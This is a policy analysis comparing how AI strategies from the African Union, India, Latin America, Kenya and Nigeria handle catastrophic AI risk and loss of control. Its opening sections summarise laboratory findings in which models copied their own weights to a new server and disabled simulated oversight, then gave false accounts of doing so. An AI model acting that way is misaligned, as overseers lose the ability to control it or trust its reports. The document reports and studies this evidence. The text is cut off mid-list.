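# Frontier and catastrophic AI risk in the AI strategies of the African Union, India and Latin America

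## The risks in question and the documents compared

Since 2023 the African Union, the Indian government and groups of Latin American and Caribbean ministers have published plans and statements on how they want artificial intelligence (AI) developed, used and governed. These mostly concern growth, skills, public services, rights and the gap between countries that build AI and countries that buy it. Over the same years researchers, a few legislatures and AI companies began to treat a narrower set of dangers as a matter for public policy: the most advanced systems might escape human control, or help someone kill a great many people. The official texts differ considerably in how much they cover these dangers. India's guidelines of November 2025 include a passage on mitigating loss of control, while the Latin American declarations focus on rights and development.

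### Four terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, built by a small number of developers. A general-purpose model writes, codes and analyses on request, unlike a system made for one job such as reading X-rays. OpenAI's GPT-5 was a frontier model when it came out in August 2025. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. That cost largely explains why so few organisations develop one.

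Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of vital systems or lasting loss of human control. This would include a blackout that left several countries without running water or working hospitals for weeks, but not biased decisions by a lending algorithm, however unjust.

Misuse at scale is the deliberate use of AI to harm very many people, for example through cyberattack, biological weapons or mass manipulation. A chatbot could coach someone with no laboratory training through producing a dangerous pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help of this kind. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds novices back.

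Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human direction in ways people cannot correct or stop. For example, a system might copy itself onto servers its developer does not know about and keep working after the developer tries to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found only partial examples of this, all in laboratory tests. One model copied what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. Other models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. The same models could not reliably manage practical steps such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers, and the reviewers judged that systems of the day lacked the abilities that loss of control would require. That judgement may soon be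 out of date, because their evidence stops at December 2025 and they found that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The phrase "loss of control" also has a much milder use, and this matters for anyone reading policy documents. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared definitions and found that even the two with the broadest expert backing disagree. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it is enough that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A coding assistant that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions arguably meets that test already. It would not meet the test in the international report, where regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues therefore sort cases into three degrees:

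- "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain;
- "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain;
- "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and of the utmost severity, such as human extinction.

The rough upper limit for deviation, about $1.4 billion in economic losses at today's prices, is borrowed from a US national risk assessment. A ministry that writes "loss of control" could mean any of the three, and only the surrounding text can show which.

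### How seriously experts and governments take these risks

Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree. Some researchers think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will detect dangerous behaviour in time. The report's advisory panel included nominees from Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Rwanda. The panel gave technical feedback and endorsed no policy, but those countries' governments were at least aware of the subject by February 2026.

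*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), the most careful audit of that evidence, rates loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. The audit checked whether each of 19 experimental studies measured what it set out to measure, covered the whole ability, and produced a result that would hold outside the laboratory. Failing any one of these checks downgraded a study's finding to "speculative".

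Of the abilities rated, strategic deception has the broadest support, from seven assessments. The two available studies on autonomous replication disagree. The evidence is slightly against situational awareness, meaning a model's grasp of what it is and whether someone is testing it. That rating seems at odds with the international report, which found that leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably. Uuk and colleagues doubt that the tests can distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text.

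The audit covered studies chosen partly for their influence, which favours striking results, yet its rating was only "weakly plausible". That rating may understate the risk, because the models covered date from mid-2025 at the latest and no responsible researcher would run the most convincing experiment, which is to release a dangerous system and see what happens. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so the modest rating is somewhat more credible. It seems enough to make loss of control a fair subject for a national AI plan, but it does not by itself show that a government is wrong to rank the risk below electricity supply or data protection.

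Some lawmakers have addressed loss of control without waiting for better evidence. According to Stix and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53, now law, counts it among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers should identify and report. The EU's code lists it as one of four systemic risks for developers to assess. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) devotes a section to assessing loss-of-control risk.

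### What each kind of document can oblige anyone to do

California's act binds companies, but almost none of the African, Indian and Latin American documents do. Their titles only roughly indicate their legal force.

A declaration is a joint political statement by ministers or governments that creates no legal duty. Its verbs usually reflect this. In the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), seventeen delegations "recognise", "reaffirm" and "will promote", and no clause commits a country to pass a law. In the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), ministers agreed to start analysing whether they needed new legal frameworks and set up a working group under Chile. Twenty countries signed it, according to InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence*. A year later, in the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), ministers approved a regional roadmap while stressing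 each country's power to set policy according to its own interests. The third summit produced a new twelve-month roadmap, according to *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), a summary in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). More than 20 countries agreed to it, the news site SciDev.Net reported in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*.

*Regional Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a database entry from the Ecuadorian academic network CEDIA, calls the Santiago meeting "politically-binding". The label is fair if it means that a government that ignores what it signed may have to explain itself to its neighbours, though no court could hear a complaint against it.

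A strategy is a government plan that sets aims and actions for AI, usually without legal force. The African Union's Executive Council, made up of member states' ministers, endorsed the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra. The strategy "calls upon" member states to act, so a state that does nothing breaks no rule. However, the ministers can ask the African Union Commission, the Union's secretariat, to report on the five-year implementation plan that the strategy assigns to it. The plan runs from 2025 to 2030, with a midterm review in 2027, according to the OECD's summary, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, names Senegal, Benin, Egypt, Rwanda and Mauritius as countries that already had national strategies before the continental one.

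A policy states what a government has decided to do and how its own departments should act. Ministers can enforce it on officials through budgets and instructions, but a private company that disregards it faces no penalty unless a law provides for one. Governments use "policy" and "strategy" loosely. Peru's strategy for 2026–2030, for instance, is based on a formal ministerial resolution, according to the OECD database entry *Declaración de Santiago para promover una inteligencia artificial ética*. The strategy is meant to coordinate what the state does, so it applies most naturally to public bodies.

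MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) come from a committee appointed by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The committee favoured voluntary measures, some of which might later become mandatory. It saw no present need for a separate AI law because existing statutes on information technology, data protection, consumers and crime already cover many of the risks. AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), a law firm's briefing, likewise describes a mix of new institutions, voluntary measures and technical tools. The junior minister Jitin Prasada went further in parliament in December 2025, saying that the guidelines do not allow high-risk AI to be deployed without restriction, according to Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). This cannot be literally true, because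 the guidelines only recommend conduct and cannot forbid anything. Stopping a deployment in India would take one of the existing statutes and a regulator willing to use it.

A bill is a proposed law and binds no one until the legislature enacts it. Stix and colleagues cite a US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require the Department of Energy to evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios. A law binds whoever it names, and courts or regulators can enforce it. But some laws are mostly declarations that the state will promote a technology, so a reader has to look for the duty, the authority in charge and the penalty before concluding that anyone must behave differently.

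The table gives the regional documents and India's guidelines first, then some of the main national texts.

| Document | Issuer | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Declaración de Santiago* | Latin American and Caribbean ministers and senior officials | 23–24 October 2023 | None; political commitment |
| African Union strategy | African Union Executive Council | 18–19 July 2024 | None on member states; guides the Commission's work |
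| *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* | Ministers and senior officials, 17 delegations | 8–9 August 2024 | None; political commitment |
| *Declaration of Montevideo* | Latin American and Caribbean ministers and senior officials | 3–4 October 2024 | None; approves a roadmap |
| India's guidelines (MeitY) | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | 5 November 2025 | None of their own; existing laws apply |
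| *Santo Domingo Declaration* | Latin American and Caribbean ministers and senior officials | 25–26 June 2026 | None; approves a 12-month roadmap |
| Rwanda: National AI Policy | Cabinet | April 2023 | Guides public bodies |
| Kenya: AI Strategy 2025–2030 | Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy | March 2025 | Guides public bodies |
| Brazil: Bill 2338/2023 | Federal Senate, which passed it in December 2024 | Introduced May 2023 | As a bill, none |
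| Peru: Law 31814 | Congress | July 2023 | Law |
| Peru: National AI Strategy 2026–2030 | Presidency of the Council of Ministers | 2026 | Ministerial resolution; coordinates state bodies |

### A four-step reading scale

A document's legal force does not show how much attention it gives to catastrophic risk, and a binding law may contain nothing about it. A second test therefore uses a four-step scale to measure how far a document goes in addressing a given risk. The example sentences below are invented, and all concern loss of control.

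- Absent. "AI systems used in public services shall be fair, transparent and respectful of privacy." The sentence may be admirable, but it has no bearing on systems that people cannot stop.
- Named. "Emerging challenges include deepfakes, job losses and loss of control over advanced AI." The risk appears in a list and the drafters move on.
- Explained. "An AI agent with access to the electricity grid could hide its actions from operators and resist shutdown, leaving them unable to restore supply." Now there is a mechanism and a consequence.
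- Acted on. "The national cybersecurity agency shall test every AI agent connected to the grid for resistance to shutdown, and receives 20 million a year to do so." Someone has a duty, a budget or responsibility for the risk.

A reader can repeat the test on a real document by taking one risk at a time, finding the passage that goes furthest in addressing it, and writing down the sentence that justifies the score. The same document can easily score "explained" on cyberattack and "absent" on loss of control.

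"The ministry may consider research on loss of control" stays at "named", because "may consider" gives nobody a task. A strategy without legal force can still reach the top step if it assigns the risk to a particular body, and a law can reach it even if it doesn't explain the risk. Reaching the top step doesn't show that the agency ever ran a test or received the money, because the step records only what the drafters assigned.

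### Dates and missing keywords

A fair score also depends on when each document was written. Ministers met in Santiago in October 2023, the month before the Bletchley summit. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, after the African Union strategy and the meetings in Cartagena and Montevideo. India's committee finished ten months later and could have read it, and the delegations in Santo Domingo had the second edition as well. The same omission is therefore harder to excuse in 2026 than in 2023. Even so, an early date is only a partial excuse. Drafters in 2023 lacked most of the experimental evidence, but the idea that machines might escape human control was old. Bengio and colleagues point out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener were among the founders of computing who raised it.

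Searching for a phrase is also a poor substitute for reading. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the implications of advanced AI. Most never used the term "loss of control", but the reviewers found 40 loss-of-control scenarios by checking what the works described against four published definitions. If specialists avoid the term, ministers' advisers will too, as often in Spanish, Portuguese or French as in English. Passages about shutdown, systems that hide what they are doing, or who keeps the final say are better clues.

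Readers can just as easily find a risk of losing control of AI in passages that don't describe it. The *Declaración de Santiago* includes human oversight and decision-making among its principles, and its signatories accepted that many scenarios remain "impensados", not yet thought of. Neither passage describes an AI system that people cannot stop. Human oversight can mean that an official must review an algorithm's decision on a welfare claim, which has little to do with such a system. The word "safe" is even weaker evidence, because its meaning varies from text to text. Where a passage could be read either way, the lower step is the safer score, and quoting the wording beside it lets another reader disagree.

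## The African Union strategy

Most of the African Union strategy's more than sixty pages are about using AI in farming, health, schools, public services and business to develop the continent. One of its fifteen action areas concerns technical standards for safe and secure AI systems. Existential risk appears only in one recommendation on diplomacy, near the end. The strategy gives far more space to familiar harms, which it sorts into four categories.

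### Four families of risk

Environmental risks come first. Training and running AI systems uses a lot of energy, which adds to carbon emissions. Data centres need fresh water for cooling, sometimes in regions already short of it, and discarded hardware becomes electronic waste.

The African Union strategy uses the term "system-level risks" for bias and loss of privacy. An AI system can deepen inequality if it learns from biased data or operates where discrimination is already entrenched. When systems collect personal data, that data can also be misused. The strategy singles out children, women and girls, whom criminals already target online, as at risk from such misuse.

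Structural risks concern who gains and who loses as the technology spreads. AI could widen the gap between men and women in jobs and digital access, put people out of work, and leave those without internet access or skills further behind. Structural risks also include those to intellectual property, because generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) draws on other people's material.

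The fourth family, risks to African values, is the most distinctive. It covers disinformation and hate speech that damage social cohesion, manipulated elections, unlawful surveillance, and AI systems that appropriate or misrepresent indigenous knowledge. The drafters also feared that AI from outside Africa would undermine national sovereignty, a worry about losing control to developers abroad rather than to the AI systems themselves.

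The strategy does not estimate the likelihood or severity of any risk it lists. Without those estimates, the list cannot reflect the usual argument for attending to catastrophic risk, which is that a small chance of enormous harm can outweigh a near-certain modest one. But the strategy does not dismiss extreme risks as too remote to plan for or as a problem for richer countries.

### Safety as protection from intruders

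The strategy's section on safety and security opens by roughly defining AI systems as safe and secure when unauthorised or malicious people cannot get into them, no data breaches occur, and any breach that does happen is promptly found and isolated. This is a reasonable definition of cybersecurity, but it doesn't cover harms that involve no intruder. A model could fully meet it while explaining to an authorised user how to grow a pathogen, or while hiding its actions from the company that runs it.

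The rest of the section is broader, covering disinformation, online violence against women, digital, political and physical threats, and autonomous weapons. It also describes one way AI could help start a war. In this scenario, a government's forecasting system wrongly predicts that a neighbour is about to attack, so the government moves troops to the border as a precaution. The neighbour's own system detects the movement and predicts an attack, so the neighbour mobilises. This mobilisation makes the first system's mistaken prediction look correct.

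The African Union strategy describes this loop in one sentence, without the example, but it gives a cause and a consequence, so it rates as "explained" on the four-step scale. People in the loop go wrong by believing the output, but they still make each decision and could switch the systems off, so this is not loss of control as defined here.

The Union itself has since moved towards AI-assisted conflict prediction. In its *Communiqué* (2026), the African Union Peace and Security Council, which handles conflicts for the Union, asked the African Union Commission to bring AI tools, including "predictive analytics", into the Continental Early Warning System. Ministers asked for attention to ethics and limited capacity but did not mention false predictions. An early-warning system that advises mediators is less dangerous than one that advises generals, but it would still be the obvious place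 to test for the error that the strategy describes.

### What the drafters took from the British annex

In a footnote, the strategy cites the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* as the source for its digital, political and physical threats. The UK government published this annex with a discussion paper on frontier AI written for the Bletchley summit. It updated the web page in April 2025, so the wording may differ slightly from what the African drafters read.

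| Subject | British annex | African Union strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of safety and security | Protection, wellbeing and autonomy of the population | Replaced with keeping out intruders and containing breaches |
| Digital threats | Cyberattack, fraud, scams, impersonation, child sexual abuse images | Kept; adds gender-based violence and illegal surveillance |
| Political threats | Synthetic media that erode democratic engagement and trust in government | Kept almost word for word |
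| Physical threats | Generative AI inside physical systems, including critical infrastructure | Kept; adds military systems |
| Less skilled attackers | Almost certain to manage attacks previously beyond them | Dropped |
| Technological surprise | Further, unanticipated threats almost certain | Dropped |
| Terrorism | Help with propaganda, recruitment, weapons development and attack planning | Dropped |
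| Weapon instruction | Help in assembling knowledge for attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones | Dropped |
| Large organisations' misuse of AI | Possible cascading failures | Dropped |
| Frontier AI | Defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced | Dropped |
| Loss of control | No entry | No entry |

The strategy's most serious omission is the weapons risk. The British analysts thought generative AI could help violent groups gather knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They noted that attackers would still need components, equipment and practical know-how, but judged that these barriers had been falling and that AI could make them fall faster. The strategy covers none of this, so it scores "absent" on biological misuse.

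The drafters may have left out terrorism and weapons unintentionally. The three kinds of threat they kept all appear in the annex's opening summary, while the entries on terrorism and weapons appear only in the detailed part, so someone working from the summary would have missed them. This cannot explain every omission, because the summary also includes the warnings about less skilled attackers and technological surprise, which the drafters left out too.

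The borrowing caused two other problems. The UK Government expressly excluded military risks from the annex, so the footnote cannot support the item on military systems that the African drafters added. The analysts also considered risks only up to 2025, because progress was hard to predict. The African strategy runs from 2025 to 2030, so its main list of security threats was not intended to cover most of that period. The international safety report recorded that several developers added safeguards during 2025 against the weapons risk that the African drafters had left out.

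The strategy would not have covered loss of control even if it had included the full annex. According to the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, that subject is in the companion discussion paper. The strategy's footnote links to a page under that paper's web address, and the link contains the strategy's only use of the word "frontier".

### Existential risks and "advanced" systems

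The terms "loss of control", "catastrophic" and "biological" do not occur in the strategy's running text. "Human control" occurs once, in a summary of a 2021 resolution by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's human rights monitor. In that resolution, the Commission asked states to maintain human control over AI and said that this should become a codified human rights principle. The strategy does not include human control among its own eight guiding principles. Loss of control therefore scores "absent".

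The word "existential" also occurs once, in a recommendation that the African Union Commission lead Africa's participation in global debates about AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". "Named" is a fairer score for this than "acted on". The recommendation gives a specific body a task, but the task is to represent Africa in debates, and the strategy contains no explanation of what the risks are, how they might arise or what position Africa should take.

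The recommendation still has some value. It accepts that existential risk is a proper subject for African diplomacy, and it gives the Commission grounds to speak when the subject comes up. One possible setting is the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. It was an attempt to broaden a discussion in which countries with less AI capacity have had little influence, writes Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*

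The strategy's "Call for Action", a list of requests near the front, includes a more practical one, that member states develop regulation for the safety and security challenges of "advanced and complex AI Systems". This could become the basis for rules on frontier models. However, the strategy sets no threshold of computing power or ability and gives no examples, so "advanced and complex" could equally describe a bank's fraud detector. A government that also adopted the strategy's idea of safety could meet the request with an ordinary cybersecurity law.

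The strategy also proposes a regional, independent AI Ethics Board to review applications from research groups that plan "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. Review before development is a demanding requirement that few governments apply to frontier models. The strategy does not specify whether the board could refuse an application or who would have to submit one. It also has no provision that would subject the leading developers, which are mostly American and Chinese, to the board's review.

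The Call for Action also asks the African Union Commission for African-led research on the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI to people, economies, value systems and "their futures". Elsewhere, the strategy suggests funding such work through research grants, fellowships and university chairs. This request could cover loss of control of AI or a decline in local languages over fifty years. One passage narrows it to long-term "ethical" risks, which makes studies of topics like language decline more likely, though the choice will rest with whoever awards the grants.

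### From the May 2024 draft to the final text

The African Union Commission prepared the *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) with technical and financial support from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and circulated the full draft two months before ministers adopted the strategy. The core of the safety section hardly changed between the draft and the adopted version. The draft already contains the definition, the British threats and the escalation loop.

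In May, the draft recommendation on existential risks called for a new African Alliance on AI to act as a political bloc in global debates "and decision-making". The July version gave this role to the Commission and dropped the reference to decision-making. The aim was narrower, but the Commission already existed, while an alliance would have needed members, money and a secretariat.

Before the text was final, the drafters cut an annex that distinguished narrow AI, built for one task, from "strong" AI, which could perform the full range of human cognitive tasks and did not yet exist. The annex only defined terms, but without it the strategy doesn't describe the kind of system people usually have in mind when they discuss existential risk. The drafters also removed a plan for a shared knowledge base on AI safety and a recommendation to regulate AI surveillance, particularly where it hampers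 human rights defenders. They may have cut the surveillance recommendation because governments use such systems and ministers had to approve the text.

The word "control" can be used loosely in these documents. The draft says AI "raises concerns about control", but the concern is whether people still choose what they read and watch. In a smaller edit, the drafters removed the word for the final version.

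The Call for Action, a list that includes the request for rules on advanced systems, was added after the May draft. It also calls on the Commission to host an annual safety conference and set up an expert group on peace and security. The draft had proposed both without saying who would be responsible. The draft also had a sentence on the cost of the regional programmes, with "ZZZ million" as a placeholder. The final text gives no figure, only a promise to mobilise resources.

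### What has become of the promised bodies

The strategy's first phase covers 2025 and 2026 and includes designating centres of excellence. A second phase is due in 2028, after a review. As of December 2026, the first phase is almost over, and only the expert group, one of the three main safety promises, has clearly taken shape.

The Peace and Security Council created an Advisory Group on AI in June 2024, with nine members from across Africa, according to Eastleigh Voice's *AU calls for stronger AI regulations to tackle terrorism and political instability*. Ministers adopted the strategy a month later, so the group is only partly a result of it. The group has a renewable four-year term and should report every six months, according to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*. Its remit covers peacebuilding, elections, cybersecurity, early warning, misinformation and the ethics of military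 AI. Loss of control is not listed, although a broad reading of military AI could include it.

In April 2026 the African Union Peace and Security Council noted progress on the group's policy brief. It also asked the Commission to speed up work on a comprehensive study and a Common African Position (an agreed line for international negotiations). Nearly two years after the group's creation, its main products were unfinished. The Council also asked for periodic reports on emerging risks, which the group could use to raise new dangers without a change of mandate.

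The centre of excellence has made less progress. The strategy proposes a centre for AI safety and security that would analyse risks in digital space and to political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure. As proposed, this moves attacks on infrastructure to "acted on", because a particular body would be responsible for studying them. In April 2026 the Council told the Commission only to "explore" a centre of excellence on AI in general, for research, policy coordination and training. The proposed name did not include safety. Such a centre could still employ people to test models or study misuse, but they would compete for money with every other use of AI.

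There is less evidence about the annual safety conference. When the Council listed recent AI events in its April 2026 decision, it mentioned a policy dialogue in Addis Ababa and a start-up conference in Algiers, but no safety conference. Since it included a start-up conference, it would probably have included a conference on its own subject, so the series had most likely not begun. The African Union reported that the policy dialogue, held in May 2025, drew participants from more than 40 African countries under a theme of prosperity and collaboration.

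Dersso and Habu (2026), researchers at Amani Africa, a think tank in Addis Ababa, view the Council's direction more favourably in *From Optimism to AI Realism*. They see the April decision as the start of a shift from enthusiasm to realism. They want the Council to look harder at autonomous weapons and drones, energy and water use, job losses, and surveillance and other human rights abuses. In 2024, the strategy's drafters had already raised all of these subjects except drones. Dersso and Habu do not press the Union to add loss of control or biological misuse to its agenda.

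Dersso and Habu also warn that different parts of the Union are making AI policy separately. The Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, produced its own AI roadmap in February 2024. The strategy followed five months later and cites a 2021 report on AI and development from the same agency and an expert panel, but does not mention the roadmap. This fragmentation is a particular problem for catastrophic risk, which no part of the Union is responsible for, because a peace and security group can treat it as a technical matter and a development agency can treat it as a security matter.

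### The Kigali declaration

African governments returned to the subject on 4 April 2025, when they signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Rwanda. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025) gives 54 signatories, including the African Union itself, while *A is for Africa*, by the law firm Deneys, refers to representatives of 52 countries. The declaration is five pages long, including the French version.

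AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the declaration's three objectives. Signatories want to use AI to make African economies more competitive, to make Africa a world leader in "ethical, trustworthy, and inclusive" AI adoption, and to encourage sustainable and responsible design, use and governance. The objectives name no particular danger, so any concern about risk is only implied by general terms such as "ethical" and "trustworthy".

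The commitments are more concrete, but most are about building capacity. CIL (2025), a centre for international law in Singapore, lists African talent and research, open data, computing power under African control, an "Africa-first" market, a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, responsible national policies and an Africa AI Council. Only the national policies and the council could address severe risk. In CIL's summary, neither includes testing advanced models, reporting dangerous incidents or preparing for misuse.

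A country without computers or trained researchers cannot test a frontier model, and the fund would pay for both. But safety work would also need a share of the money, and the main commitments reserve none for it. The money may also be slow to come. A year after Kigali, the Peace and Security Council was asking the Commission to speed up the creation of an African Fund for AI, to finance infrastructure and start-ups.

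## National strategies in Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa and Morocco

The African Union strategy leaves most decisions about AI to member states, so national governments could address severe risk more fully than the Union did. Nigeria's 2024 draft strategy lists "Existential Risks" among 25 dangers but does not explain them. Kenya's strategy plans a national institute for AI risk and safety but does not mention AI systems that people cannot stop. One study describes Morocco's government as the most outspoken in Africa on the risks of advanced AI, but it quotes no Moroccan text.

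### Where each text stands

Four of the five governments have adopted an AI strategy or policy, according to *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026), a report from the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Kenya published its strategy and an implementation roadmap in March 2025. By July 2026 the government was consulting the public on a draft AI and Emerging Technologies Policy, which the strategy had called for. Nigeria's communications ministry produced a draft in August 2024 and replaced it in September 2025 with a final strategy for 2025–2029. Rwanda's policy dates from April 2023. Morocco has a roadmap called Morocco AI 2030.

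South Africa is the exception. It published a policy framework in 2024, but Buza and Taha do not include it among the seven countries, out of nine they monitor in Africa, that have adopted a strategy or policy. Their information runs to July 2026. Officials and companies can use such a framework to see which way the government is leaning, but the government can still change any of it.

### Kenya: control over data, jobs and markets

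Before writing the *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy and its partners interviewed officials and companies, held focus groups and town hall meetings, and ran an online survey. The published summaries record fears about jobs, privacy, misinformation and the loss of critical thinking, but no concern that an AI system might escape human control.

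Many of the worries concern foreign companies. "Data colonialism" is the idea that such companies take data from poorer countries much as colonial powers took raw materials, and keep most of the value. The strategy uses the term without defining it, but explains the dependence behind it. Kenya relies heavily on data centres abroad to store and process information about Kenyans, which could expose the country to exploitation of its data, outside manipulation, privacy breaches and threats to national security.

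In this passage, "loss of control" refers to foreigners controlling "critical AI data", not to AI systems acting on their own. The planned remedies also concern data, and include a national data policy, tighter rules on keeping data in the country, and regulated access to data collected in Kenya or from Kenyans.

Kenya's strategy predicts that automation will threaten jobs in manufacturing, agriculture and services, where many Kenyans work, at a time when young people already struggle to find jobs. It also reports complaints that many Kenyans in the AI industry remain stuck in entry-level work such as data annotation (labelling text or images so that models can learn from them). It later cites the same kind of work, for companies such as Sama, as evidence of a national strength. People at the town halls asked the government to consider a welfare system for workers displaced by AI, but the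 action plan mainly proposes training and a review of employment law.

Interviewees also described a "power imbalance" in which large technology companies have disproportionate influence and take opportunities from smaller firms. Kenya's strategy nevertheless places Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as infrastructure providers, among the interested parties with low influence over it. It welcomes investment by all three and cites a $1 billion digital initiative from Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 as a sign of the government's commitment. Kenya's main response to the power of large technology companies is to help local companies grow, partly by giving their products priority in public procurement.

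These remedies would do little about an AI model that its developer could not shut down. Such a model could harm Kenya even if all Kenyan data were stored in Nairobi. Some of the planned spending would still help, because a country with its own engineers and computers can test a foreign model before a hospital or power company relies on it. It is also more likely to keep services running if the model fails.

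Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, treat Kenya's concerns about data colonialism, labour displacement and platform power as near-term, and conclude that African governments pay little attention to longer-term problems such as technological dependency. That seems too harsh on Kenya, whose strategy discusses foreign data centres, reliance on foreign funding, and a supply of AI chips that a few companies dominate and export controls can cut off. The conclusion holds better for the risks of what they call "increasingly capable frontier AI systems".

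### Kenya's threat task force and safety institute

Kenya's strategy covers cyberattacks more fully than any other form of misuse. The introduction warns about automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and unauthorised surveillance. A later passage mentions automated phishing and sophisticated hacking, and notes that dependence on foreign data centres exposes Kenya to cross-border attacks. The action plan proposes detection systems across critical sectors and a task force to respond to AI-specific threats.

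This puts AI-assisted cyberattack at "acted on" on the four-step scale, because a specific task force would be responsible for it. However, the task force would sit within a National Cybersecurity Operation Centre that was itself only a proposal. The plan also never describes an attack that kills people or stops a vital system for weeks, so it addresses cyberattacks in general and would cover a catastrophic one only by extension. Its measure of success is a "100% pass rate on cybersecurity audits", but an electricity company could pass every audit and still be breached by an attacker using methods the auditors had not thought of.

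Biological misuse scores "absent". Biotechnology and drug discovery appear in the strategy only as fields that AI will improve.

Loss of control also scores "absent". The closest passage warns that "AI development might outpace the ability to govern it effectively", leading to misuse and harm. This concern is about slow lawmaking, and its proposed remedy is better regulation. The strategy also measures success by a fall in reported incidents involving "unsafe or harmful AI behaviours". The examples it gives in brackets are data breaches and privacy violations, although the phrase could include an agent that hides its actions from its operators.

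The item in Kenya's action plan most relevant to severe risk is a one-line proposal for a "national AI risk and safety institute". The plan does not specify what the institute would test, who would run it, when it would open or what it would cost. The proposal shares an objective with new safety standards and audits. Success on that objective is measured by the number of standards and regulations adopted, so the institute could contribute to a good result without testing any models. Kenya's hardware plans are more definite, with three data centres and a semiconductor factory due within five years.

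The institute's mandate is open, so it could still take up loss of control later, and Kenya already belongs to an international network of such institutes. But it could just as easily focus on other problems. Interviewees wanted Kenya to define AI safety "in the context of the Global South", which might lead the institute to work on AI's poor performance in local languages or on unreliable networks. These are real problems, but a small staff would have to choose between them and loss of control. For now, the institute does not raise Kenya's score on loss of control, because the strategy does not assign it that risk.

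Kenya plans "soft" regulation first and an AI act once the technology has matured there. This order makes sense for harms that build up gradually, since lawmakers can watch them develop and respond, but it would work badly for a harm that might be permanent the first time it happened.

### Nigeria's list of 25 risks

Nigeria's draft has a whole chapter on risk. To write it, the drafters of the Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024) borrowed from the consultancies PwC, KPMG and McKinsey, from a World Economic Forum survey of corporate risk officers, and from the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They compiled 25 risk factors and sorted them into four categories, roughly as follows:

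- Economic risks include job displacement, inequality, skill shortages and concentration of power.
- Ethical risks include threats to privacy and AI systems with the wrong values or goals.
- Societal risks include dependence on AI, misinformation, unintended consequences and existential risks.
- AI model risks include inaccurate models, unreliable systems and poor data.

Corporate sources influenced the list. It includes "Unable to quantify ROI", meaning that an organisation cannot tell whether its investment in AI has paid off, and gives this as much space as the end of humanity.

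Besides "Existential Risks", the entries "Goal alignment risk" and "Value alignment risk" bear on loss of control. Goal alignment risk presumably means that an AI system pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended. This is central to most arguments that people could lose control of advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong goal may have reason to resist correction. Value alignment risk is closely related. The draft explains neither, so loss of control scores "named".

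The draft's list also includes an "AI Arms Race". Elsewhere, the draft predicts that the countries leading in the application of AI "will rule the emerging world", which gives countries some reason to join such a race.

How the draft categorizes a risk could affect who deals with it. The draft puts misaligned goals under ethics, and it proposes an AI Ethics Expert Group, with members from universities, industry, government and civil society, to guide ethical principles. Such a group might do useful work on discrimination, but finding out whether a model has learned the wrong goal is mostly a technical problem that requires access to the model and people who know how to test it.

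After compiling the list, the drafters rate each factor for impact and probability and plot 23 of the 25 on a chart whose axes run from 0 to 5. They then begin a separate exercise, which is the only one that leads to any action. It has four stages:

1. Identify what could go wrong in implementing the national strategy.
2. Assess how likely each problem is and how much it would affect "the strategy's success".
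3. Mitigate it by making it less likely or less severe.
4. Monitor the results and update the plan as AI changes.

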